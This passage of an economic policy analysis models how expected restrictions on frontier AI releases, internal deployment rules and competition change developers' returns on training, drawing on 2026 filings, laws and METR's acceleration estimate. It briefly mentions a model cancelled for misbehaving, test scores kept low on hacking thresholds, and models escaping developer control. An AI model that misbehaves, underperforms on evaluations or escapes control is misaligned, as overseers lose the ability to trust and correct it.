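Greater capability (θ) steadily raises the benefit in the first term, but it also raises the security burden in the last term. When λ is greater than 1, the burden grows faster than the benefit while θ is below λ, so the firm uses the AI less as it improves. Once θ passes λ, the benefit grows faster and use recovers. With Choi's illustrative numbers for healthcare (λ = 2 and μ = 2), use falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then climbs to 1.68 when capability reaches 5. In retail, where breaches cost less, use rises throughout.

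Choi sets λ by dividing each industry's average breach cost by the average across all industries. This ranks industries but doesn't show which real firms are in the range where firms use AI less as it improves. The paradox also disappears if a firm can give a stronger AI no more access than a weaker one. Many firms do not manage this yet. In a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites, 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed.

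Choi's equations predict that customers' reluctance will eventually fade for models much stronger than today's, so it is a poor reason to expect lasting restriction. A stronger reason for governments to step in is that a firm ignores the losses a breach causes outsiders, such as customers whose data is stolen. In Choi's example for financial services, the firm chooses a level of 1.84. A regulator who counts outside losses equal to the firm's own, and who can limit only the firm's use of AI, would choose 0.26.

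### Why they might hold back instead

American officials most readily cite rivalry with China as a reason not to slow down. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in late 2024 to a majority in 2026, according to Lawfare. Low prices explain part of the rise, and the best closed models are still some months ahead of the Chinese ones. But if the US government keeps an American model off the market for longer than that lead, customers can switch to a similarly capable Chinese model, and attackers can download it without safeguards.

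This lead limits how long a restriction is useful, but short restrictions can still help. If open-weight models caught up in four months, defenders would still get about the first 17 weeks of the 24-week head start that Landolt and colleagues recommend. A growing Chinese share should therefore make officials favour shorter restrictions, and may make them more anxious to use the time well.

President Trump opposes both a slowdown and binding rules. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), he abandoned the May draft of his executive order over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. In December 2025, he signed an order that threatened to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. Dunne credits that order with narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and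 Texas. Trump's opposition makes a new statute less likely, but his officials still restricted Fable 5 when the model worried them.

Governments also want the strongest models for themselves. The June order offers officials early access and treats AI partly as a tool for defending federal systems. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes access to frontier AI as moving out of open politics and into national security. An official with that outlook might keep a model from the public while hoping its developer builds a stronger one. SB 53 makes a related exception by excluding lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

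Lobbying has weakened several proposals, but developers do not resist every rule. Anthropic supported SB 53, and Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates both favoured disclosure and outside audits, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Developers have more to lose if officials can block releases, so it is easier to pass a law that makes them explain a launch than one that lets officials stop it.

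### What Congress and the states could change

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If every Democrat supported an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get 60 votes, but that an override would be hard at present levels of concern, or would require rules too weak to be especially useful.

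Two proposals would let the government block models, but developers could release a model unless the government acted. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would let the government stop certain unsafe releases and let companies challenge the decision in court, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The outline of the bipartisan SAFE AI Act includes emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further with a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

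A new federal law could make restriction harder. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could halt a model, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, whereas in June the department needed only a letter. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could produce the same exploit, the case against Fable 5 would probably have failed this test.

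Congress has been slow so far. The FRONTIER Act is a bill based on disclosure and outside audits. In September its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined AI package could be ready for a House vote in December. Lau and colleagues report that by the end of November his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him. Wiblin suggests attaching popular measures to must-pass bills, which a president is less willing to veto. He sees signs that "kill switches" could win large majorities in both parties.

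States can act without the president's signature. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that on 18 November California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a model and limit the use of AI to design its successors. Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common state standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with European privacy rules. Congress could still override such laws. The Senate draft would do so, while Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws.

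Another temporary restriction is likely as models improve, because developers and federal officials can already impose one and have shown they are willing to. An emergency power to block releases is less certain, and seems most likely to come from California or a must-pass federal bill. A federal rule requiring developers to get permission before releasing any frontier model looks unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless a much worse incident leads him or enough Republicans in Congress to support one.

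## How does an expected restriction change the return on training a model?

A developer that expects another temporary restriction has to estimate how much it would cost before training a model. Losing most customers for two weeks would take away only a small part of what a successful model earns, but a restriction that lasted until a newer model came out would take away nearly all of it. The decision to train also depends on how much money the developer would save by not training, and on whether it can wait, bargain with the regulator or build a slightly different model.

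### The return with and without a restriction

Let C be the cost of training a model, R the weekly revenue it brings in after running costs, and L the number of weeks it earns well before a newer model displaces it. Revenue after running costs over that period is then RL. The developer also gains I, the value of internal deployment, so its return without a restriction is I + RL − C.

Now suppose that the developer puts the chance of a restriction at p. The restriction would last d weeks, which can't be more than L, and meanwhile the developer would keep a share a of its revenue, perhaps by selling to approved customers. Each restricted week costs R(1 − a), so the whole restriction costs R(1 − a)d. Multiplying by p gives the expected loss, and the expected return is:

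I + R[L − p(1 − a)d] − C

Any damages that the developer expects to pay for harm would be a further deduction.

The numbers in this example are invented. Training costs $5 billion, and without a restriction the model would earn $400 million a week for 26 weeks, or $10.4 billion in total. The developer is certain that a restriction will come (p = 1) and that the model will still earn a tenth of its usual revenue under it (a = 0.1). Each restricted week therefore reduces revenue by $360 million.

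| Length of restriction | Revenue lost | Return, leaving out internal use |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5.40 billion profit |
| 2 weeks | $0.72 billion | $4.68 billion profit |
| 15 weeks | $5.40 billion | Break-even |
| 24 weeks | $8.64 billion | $3.24 billion loss |
| 26 weeks (the whole useful life) | $9.36 billion | $3.96 billion loss |

The two-week restriction reduces revenue by about 7% and would not stop this developer. If the restriction lasts the model's whole useful life, training is worthwhile only if I, the value of internal use, exceeds $3.96 billion. That threshold is high, but internal use can be very valuable. At Anthropic, its value at list prices has exceeded monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, since April 2026, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

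The 24-week row matches the head start for defenders that Landolt and colleagues calculated for Mythos Preview. Their game begins with a model that already exists, so it doesn't include the developer's decision to train the next one. If a developer with these costs expected each new model to be restricted for 24 weeks, it would stop training them unless internal use covered the shortfall.

The example is deliberately harsh, because it assumes that the restriction is certain and removes 90% of revenue. If a lifetime restriction were only 50% likely, the developer could still expect a profit of $720 million, and it would expect a loss only if the chance rose above about 58%. If the restriction were certain, the developer would roughly break even by keeping 48% of its revenue. Anthropic may well keep more than 48% when it restricts only the Mythos version of a model.

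The formula treats every week as equally valuable, which is unlikely to be true. If revenue instead started at $800 million a week and fell steadily to zero over the 26 weeks, the total would still be $10.4 billion, but a restriction in the first two weeks would cost about $1.4 billion instead of $720 million. If customers adopted a new model slowly, an early restriction would cost less than $720 million, because the first weeks would bring in little revenue.

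A restriction can also keep costing the developer money after it ends, because some customers will have moved to a rival. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can leave at any time, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). But if the restriction also delays rivals, the model's useful life will end later and the developer will recover much of the lost revenue.

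A developer may care about more than money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Such a company might give up a profitable model, or train an unprofitable one for research.

### How realistic are the numbers?

Anthropic's prospectus gives some idea of the real values. El Comercio and Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, both report that more than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A useful life of 26 weeks is therefore a reasonable assumption.

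Competition helps explain why this period is so short. El Comercio cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months on average. It also cites the investment firm Morningstar, which found that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance has fallen by 97% since late 2024.

R should count only the revenue that the developer would not have had without the new model. The 80% figure does not measure this, because if Anthropic had released nothing for six months, some customers would have kept paying for the older models while others would have left for a rival.

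When R is lower, a restriction costs less but can deter developers more. If the model in the example adds only $200 million a week, a two-week restriction costs $360 million. The profit without a restriction would be $200 million, so the restriction turns it into a $160 million loss.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that in the first half of the year the company kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. If that margin and the 80% share both held in the third quarter, Anthropic's newer models together brought in almost $700 million a week after those costs. The invented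 figure of $400 million for a single model is therefore possible, but probably high.

The training cost assumed in the example may also be high. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, across all of its models. If training cost only $1 billion, the developer in the example would make a small profit even if the restriction lasted for the model's whole useful life, because it would still earn a tenth of its normal revenue, or $1.04 billion.

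The likelihood and length of a restriction are harder to estimate. The US government took part in two restrictions in 2026, and both were short, but two cases are a poor guide to much more capable models. A developer's own policy may also restrict a model. Rijo reports that Anthropic now tells investors it may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which would trigger extra safety rules.

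### Computing bills that continue during a restriction

C is the money the developer would save by not training. This may be much less than the full cost of the run if the developer has already promised to pay for the computing capacity.

Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in its amendment of 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

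According to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), the amendment of 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion, of which about $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, facilities or regulatory approval. That leaves about $680 billion in firm commitments. The total excludes $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

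Other published totals differ because they count different contracts:

- The $807 billion in a New York Times tally, which Muppidi and Hirsch report, adds up contracts at their highest possible value. It includes up to $120.5 billion for computing from SpaceX, which either company can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.
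- The $518 billion that Reuters found in an earlier confidential draft covers six partners. About 80% of it was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.
- The $417 billion in the October prospectus covers a narrower set of computing agreements. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* relays a Fortune report that added the reserved Google chips and so reached $542 billion to $567 billion.

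Anthropic's firmest spending commitment is to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which it must pay whether or not it uses their services. That commitment has grown to at least $276 billion. Infobae reports that Anthropic can cancel these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them. A government order against one of Anthropic's models would presumably not count as a breach by the supplier.

Suppose $4 billion of the $5 billion training cost in the example is for capacity that the developer has already promised to buy and cannot use for anything else. Cancelling the run would then save only $1 billion. Even if the model were restricted for its whole useful life, it would bring in $1.04 billion of revenue, so the developer would go ahead.

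At present, though, Anthropic could easily find another use for the capacity. It uses the same pool of computers for training, research and serving customers, who want more than it can supply. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of extra computing on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long ones. Training a model that it may not be able to sell would use computing that could serve customers who want its other models. While computing is scarce, the true cost of a training run is therefore what the capacity could earn elsewhere, which may be more than the contract price.

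If governments restricted every developer's strongest models at once, many companies would have idle chips, so the scarcity might end and rents would fall. Training would earn less, but it would also cost less on chips already under contract, because renting them out would bring in less money. Existing contracts would therefore weaken the deterrent until they expired. The deterrent would mainly affect new contracts, because a developer that expected long restrictions would order less capacity.

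Fixed bills also give a developer more reason to fear a long restriction. In the formula, a 10% chance of a 20-week restriction has the same expected cost as a certain two-week restriction. But a company with large debts could survive two weeks of restriction more easily than 20. The $70.7 billion that Anthropic owes within 12 months slightly exceeds a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can afford a short interruption, since its share sale added about $81.3 billion to its already large cash reserves, according to IBTimes UK. A developer with less cash might avoid building a model that has even a small chance of a long restriction.

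### Waiting for clearer rules

The formula assumes that the developer must decide now. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) compares the chance to invest with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy something later. A firm that invests uses up this option. If it can't get the money back and could learn something important by waiting, a positive expected return doesn't justify investing at once unless it also exceeds what the firm could expect from waiting.

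With the same invented numbers and no internal use, a developer that trains now expects to make $720 million if there is a 50% chance that a new law will restrict the model for its whole useful life. If the developer waits and the law fails, it trains the model and makes $5.4 billion. If the law passes, it doesn't train and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth $2.7 billion on average, as long as the delay costs nothing.

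Waiting usually costs the developer money, because rivals keep working. If each week of waiting shortens the model's useful life by a week, a developer that goes on to train the model loses $400 million for each week it waited. There is a 50% chance that it will train the model, so waiting costs $200 million a week on average. After about ten weeks, this cost cancels out the advantage of waiting.

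Uncertainty is therefore most likely to delay training when it will soon be resolved. A developer might wait a month for the result of a safety test or the details of a government scheme. It has much less reason to wait for a federal law that may take years or never pass. Waiting also has no value if the outcome would not change the developer's decision. If internal use were worth $5 billion in the example, the developer would train the model whether or not the law passed.

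A clear rule can even increase investment. A law that guaranteed a review of no more than two weeks would leave the developer in the example certain of a $4.68 billion profit, with no reason to wait. So a company that would prefer no restrictions still has good reason to favor predictable procedures.

Developers can also pay for contracts that they can leave early. The SpaceX agreement will let Anthropic leave with 90 days' notice, whereas the Amazon commitment runs until 2036. Long contracts are cheaper, and a developer needs them because it must order capacity long before it knows what customers will want. Amodei has called the range of possible demand a "cone of uncertainty" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*). Uncertainty about restrictions widens this range and makes short or cancellable contracts more attractive. It therefore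 reduces long-term investment first, and may not affect the current training run.

Uncertainty about future restrictions is sometimes a reason to start training early. Training takes months, so a developer that waits for the rules will have nothing to sell when they arrive, while one that has already started may be nearly finished. Starting early makes most sense if the developer can stop partway and avoid the remaining cost.

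### Threats to block a finished model

A regulator may threaten to block a model if it turns out to be too dangerous. By the time the regulator decides, the developer has already paid for training, and blocking the release won't recover that sunk cost.

Suppose that a model would bring society $10 billion of benefits and $8 billion of harm, and would cost $5 billion to train. Before training, the regulator would like to prevent the project because it would leave society $3 billion worse off. Once the $5 billion has been spent, releasing the model makes society $2 billion better off than blocking it. A regulator that considers only the remaining benefits and harms will allow the release. The developer can predict this, so the threat of a block does not stop it from training the model.

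Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the same problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using the example of houses on a flood plain. A government may not want anyone to build there. But once people have built houses, it will want to pay for flood defences, so the builders can ignore its warnings.

In this example, the regulator changes its mind after training only if the harm is between $5 billion and $10 billion. If the model would do $20 billion of harm, the regulator should block it however much the developer has spent. Sunk costs therefore weaken a threat most for moderately dangerous models and least for very dangerous ones. This assumes the regulator can tell them apart, and the developer will argue that its model is one of the safer ones.

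A long ban on Anthropic's best models would give Google, Amazon and SpaceX a reason to lobby against the ban. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. According to IBTimes UK, one customer of SpaceX's AI business accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and a Bloomberg source identified that customer as Anthropic.

Sunk costs weaken the developer's position, however, if the regulator wants concessions and can credibly threaten to restrict the model. After training, the developer in the earlier example would give up as much as $9.36 billion to avoid a restriction lasting the model's whole useful life. It would have abandoned the project before training began if it had expected to give up more than $5.4 billion. Economists call it a hold-up problem when one side can demand more after the other has spent its money. Anthropic's concessions to get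 Fable 5 back on sale in June look like an example.

The effect on investment thus depends on what the developer expects the regulator to do. If the developer expects the regulator to back down, it will train models that a firm threat of restriction would have deterred. If it fears that the regulator will make expensive demands after it has paid for training, it may abandon a good project.

A regulator can make its threat more believable by acting before pretraining, when the developer can still save most of the money. It may also block one model, even if that leaves the public somewhat worse off, so that other developers take the next threat seriously. The June directive may have had that effect, though its short duration probably weakened the effect.

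A developer's promise to restrict itself has a similar weakness, because the temptation to sell is greatest once the model is finished. OpenAI still cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, though it may have lost less than the full cost of a training run if some of the work went into GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Models just below a threshold

Many rules apply only above a threshold, such as an amount of computing used in training or a level of hacking ability. A developer can avoid these restrictions by building a slightly weaker model.

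Suppose the weaker model costs $4 billion to train and earns $320 million a week for 26 weeks. Its profit is $4.32 billion, compared with $5.4 billion for the stronger model if nobody restricts it. Each week of restriction costs the developer of the stronger model $360 million, so the weaker model is the better choice once the developer expects more than three weeks of restriction. The stronger model would still be profitable until the restriction reached 15 weeks. Three weeks is only slightly longer than Fable 5 was off the market, so restrictions like those of 2026 could change what developers build even if the restrictions are far too short to make developers stop building.

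Spending on the training run falls by $1 billion in this example, but total investment may not fall. If the rule counts only the computing used in training, the developer can spend the money on reaching the same abilities another way, and the public may get a model that is just as dangerous. o1-mini showed that this is possible. A threshold based on hacking ability is harder to evade this way, and it gives the developer a reason to leave that ability out, but also a reason to hope for a low test score whatever the model can really do.

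Building a weaker model to stay below the threshold may become less attractive to developers if many of them do it. Their products would be hard to tell apart, and prices would fall. Each developer would then have more reason to cross the threshold and offer a more capable model.

A developer that crosses the threshold has little reason to stop just above it. Consider a rule that restricts every model above the threshold for four weeks, during which the model earns a tenth of its normal revenue. To earn as much over 26 weeks as a model just below the threshold, a restricted model would need normal weekly revenue about 16% higher, before counting any extra training cost. A fixed threshold can therefore reduce investment in models slightly above it and increase investment in much stronger ones. A regulator could avoid this by making restrictions longer as the measured danger rises, so that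 a model slightly over the threshold was restricted for only a few days.

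## Would developers still train a model that only they could use?

In the invented example of a $5 billion model restricted for its whole useful life, the developer would train it only if internal use were worth more than $3.96 billion. Whether a real developer could gain that much depends largely on whether the model helps it build something else to sell.

### What a developer gains without general release

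A model that is too dangerous to sell may still be very useful inside the company. Its most valuable internal use is probably AI research, because that helps the developer finish the next model sooner. The developer can also let its staff do more with the model than customers could. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that may read private code or start training runs.

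A developer can also use a withheld model to train cheaper-to-run models for release. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to give answers similar to those of a large "teacher" model, and can keep much of the teacher's ability. Meta used this method in 2025, when it trained Llama 4 Maverick partly on the outputs of Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that it had not released.

Distillation is a promising way to earn money from a model with a few dangerous skills, because the developer can leave hacking and biology out of the questions used to train the student. It is less promising if the danger comes from general ability, because a student that copies its teacher well may be restricted too. Students can also copy bad behavior, so GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled for misbehaving, might have been a poor teacher.

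Developers can use a withheld model to run their existing business. Thousands of Google employees were already using Gemini 4 Argon before its general release, according to InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* lists some of the results that Google claims:

- Argon improved on a published benchmark for a quantum-computing routine by 40% within minutes.
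- A team of Argon agents found ways to save memory in Google's data centres, which have freed more than 300 tebibytes so far.
- Argon agents are helping to rewrite old code in Rust, a language that prevents many common security flaws. One of these projects has more than 800,000 lines.

Google expects the memory savings to reach at most one pebibyte, or about 1.1 million gigabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per gigabyte, that is worth about $22 million, far less than the cost of a frontier model. Google could gain much more by using a model to improve a large business such as advertising, where customers never use the model directly. Anthropic mainly sells access to its models and has no such business. A limit on customer access would therefore probably deter specialist AI companies more than large technology companies.

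Finally, a developer can sell to governments and a few approved customers. *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* (Moon, 2026) reports that Google first offered Argon through Fairwind, a programme for governments and trusted partners. Trusted security specialists get the model without its usual limits on hacking, so they may be willing to pay more than the public would. But Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that partners may not resell or share their access, so the programme excludes companies that want to build the model into a product for the public.

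Each of 200 approved organisations would have to pay about $104 million a year to replace the $400 million a week in the example. A government might pay that for a military advantage. It could also bargain hard, because it would know the developer had few other buyers.

### How much does a model speed up research?

Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company based the estimate on Slack messages and other internal records, and that about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time.

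Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such estimates and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The figure also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments, Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without making the next model arrive much sooner.

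METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and published their findings on 5 November. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, they calculated that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

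METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but that figure was a judgement rather than a measurement. Employees estimated in Slack polls that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's productivity can rise much more than the whole company's. The index may also exaggerate the improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

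The acceleration becomes clear only when the analysis includes models that outsiders could not use, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But Anthropic may have trained these three in the hope of selling them later, so they don't show that internal use alone would have justified the cost.

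By a rough calculation, the speed-up might be worth $4.2 billion, slightly more than the $3.96 billion needed. This assumes a developer would work at 1.2 times its old pace without AI and at twice its old pace with it, which fits METR's central estimates. Work that would take 26 weeks without AI would then take 15.6, so the next model would arrive 10.4 weeks early. The calculation also assumes that model would earn $400 million a week.

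That result credits one new model with everything AI contributes, although the developer could have used its older models. If the new model raises the pace only from 1.7 to 2 times, its successor arrives about four weeks early, which is worth $1.6 billion. Both results assume that rivals don't speed up and, more importantly, that the developer will be able to sell the successor.

### Does automated research favour the leader?

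In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect internal use to become more valuable than this calculation suggests. They argue that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, and that the company with the best model can automate their work first. Faster research then helps that company build a better model, which can automate more of the work, so the leading company can most easily extend its lead. Stix and colleagues think developers may reduce outside access to gain an advantage in this competition, and may keep some of their best models internal for as long as they use them.

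If they are right, a limit on customer access would hardly deter the leading developer, which might have withheld the model anyway. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus comes close to this view by claiming that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to build better AI.

The argument holds only if research keeps speeding up as models improve and rivals cannot quickly copy the gains. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times and had little confidence in that conclusion. On the second condition, Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, in thezvi's view, although it was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Rivals may have sped up too, or higher benchmark scores may not have made Anthropic's products much better. Developers have not yet reduced their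 releases much; Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November.

### What existing rules miss

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. In most of them, lawyers could interpret "deploy" to include a company's use of its own model. Kwon and Casper looked at how four of the main frameworks would work in practice and found three gaps.

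One gap in regulation is unclear coverage of internal use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both mention such use, but neither defines how "extensively" a developer must use a model before legal duties begin. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, could be enforced only for models that a developer releases to outsiders.

Another is that developers can keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to new systems between the periodic reports that the rules mostly rely on. The California and New York laws require quarterly summaries, but they don't define which changes would require a new disclosure before the next report.

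The last gap is that regulators may not even know an internal model exists, whereas customers and outside researchers notice what a released model does. METR's work at Anthropic shows how much outsiders can miss. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from a private version of the same report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details could show others how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That is a good reason to withhold the details from competitors, but a weak reason to withhold them from a regulator that can protect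 secrets.

There is also a dispute about whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the company's "own use" in the EU. Kwon and Casper think this wording suggests that the Act covers internal systems. They consider its research exemption narrow because a company must develop and use the system solely for scientific research, so a model that also writes the company's ordinary software would not qualify.

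Developers have a stronger argument about general-purpose models, which the Act covers separately. Kwon and Casper say that these rules apply once a company builds the model into an AI system. But recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes a company's own model from them if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could say that AI research is such a process. A regulator could reply that the research is essential to the developer's next product. A company that used the model only in California could also argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU.

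### Restricting release, internal use or training

Rules on release and rules on internal use affect different parts of a developer's return. Suppose internal research with the $5 billion model is worth another $5 billion, spread evenly over 26 weeks. Under a ban on general release, the developer would still earn a tenth of its normal revenue by selling to approved customers.

| Rule | Value of internal research | Revenue from sales | Return after training cost |
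|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | $5.00 billion | $10.40 billion | $10.40 billion profit |
| 90-day wait before internal research | $2.53 billion | $10.40 billion | $7.93 billion profit |
| No general release | $5.00 billion | $1.04 billion | $1.04 billion profit |
| No general release and a 14-day wait | $4.62 billion | $1.04 billion | $0.66 billion profit |
| No general release and a 90-day wait | $2.53 billion | $1.04 billion | $1.43 billion loss |

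The 90-day wait and the release ban together deter this developer, but neither does alone, because the developer can earn enough from the activity that remains legal. A release ban also encourages it to use a finished model internally, where outsiders see less, while a wait encourages it to sell the model sooner.

A ban on training would prevent both uses, but officials would have to act before anyone could test the models, so they would probably block some harmless ones. The compulsory tests that Amodei proposed in June would cover a model's ability to automate AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But if the tests come just before release, the developer may already have used the model for research for months.

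Anthropic's 14-day wait applies at this earlier stage. It starts when training ends and covers only research that makes future models more capable, so work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would give people time to study a model before it helped build the next one.

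The wait matters more as AI does more of the research. If developers need each model to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however fast the models work. A 14-day wait allows up to 26, so it would hardly limit a very fast cycle.

With the longer wait, a model that Anthropic finished training in July 2026 would have become available for this research only in October, by which time the company had finished at least one newer model. Researchers would nearly always have been working with a model that was no longer Anthropic's best.

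Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic checks the 14 days, and that the company decides what counts as safety work. An evaluator with access to records of what each model did could at least check the 14 days. Deciding what counts as safety work is harder, because a better way to test or supervise a model can also help make it more capable. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries more about the regulator, according to Freedom Bunker. He argues that Amodei's plan has no safeguard against officials who misuse their power, and that large developers would end up writing the rules. Officials would have less discretion if the wait were fixed at 90 days than if they could extend it.

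### Who would pay for it?

Using a model only internally helps a developer cover its costs only if it eventually saves money or produces something to sell. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which the company expects in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic's draft prospectus stated that new models drive usage and revenue, so the company needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

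Even with no revenue, Anthropic's cash reserves and the money from its share sale would cover roughly two years of its computing commitments, not counting wages. But it would still have revenue from selling older and weaker models, and that could pay for a withheld model as long as rivals did not offer customers something much better.

Investors have sometimes paid for AI research without expecting sales soon. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, although it planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. But $3 billion is less than the cost of the model in the example, and those investors presumably still expected a product eventually.

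A developer can therefore probably finance one or even several models that it cannot sell, if investors believe that a later one will reach the market. Raising the money is much harder if investors expect governments to restrict every stronger model too. Faster research would then only bring the next restricted model sooner, and the developer would have to recover its costs from distilled models, savings in its own business and a few approved buyers.

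## Does competition cancel the deterrent?

A developer that expects governments to restrict its next model will also consider what its rivals are allowed to sell. Customers can't switch to a better model if the restriction covers every rival, but if it covers only one developer, another can train an equivalent model and take that developer's customers.

### Two developers

Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to spend $5 billion on training a new model (all the numbers are invented). If neither does, each makes $3 billion from its older models. If only one does, it takes the other's customers and makes $5.4 billion after training costs, while the other makes nothing. If both do, competition lowers prices and each makes $2 billion.

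Now suppose a restriction limits a new model to approved customers for its whole useful life, and those customers pay $1 billion for it. The developer can still sell its older models to everyone else, but it loses those sales if its rival is free to sell a new model. The table gives A's profit and then B's, in billions of dollars.

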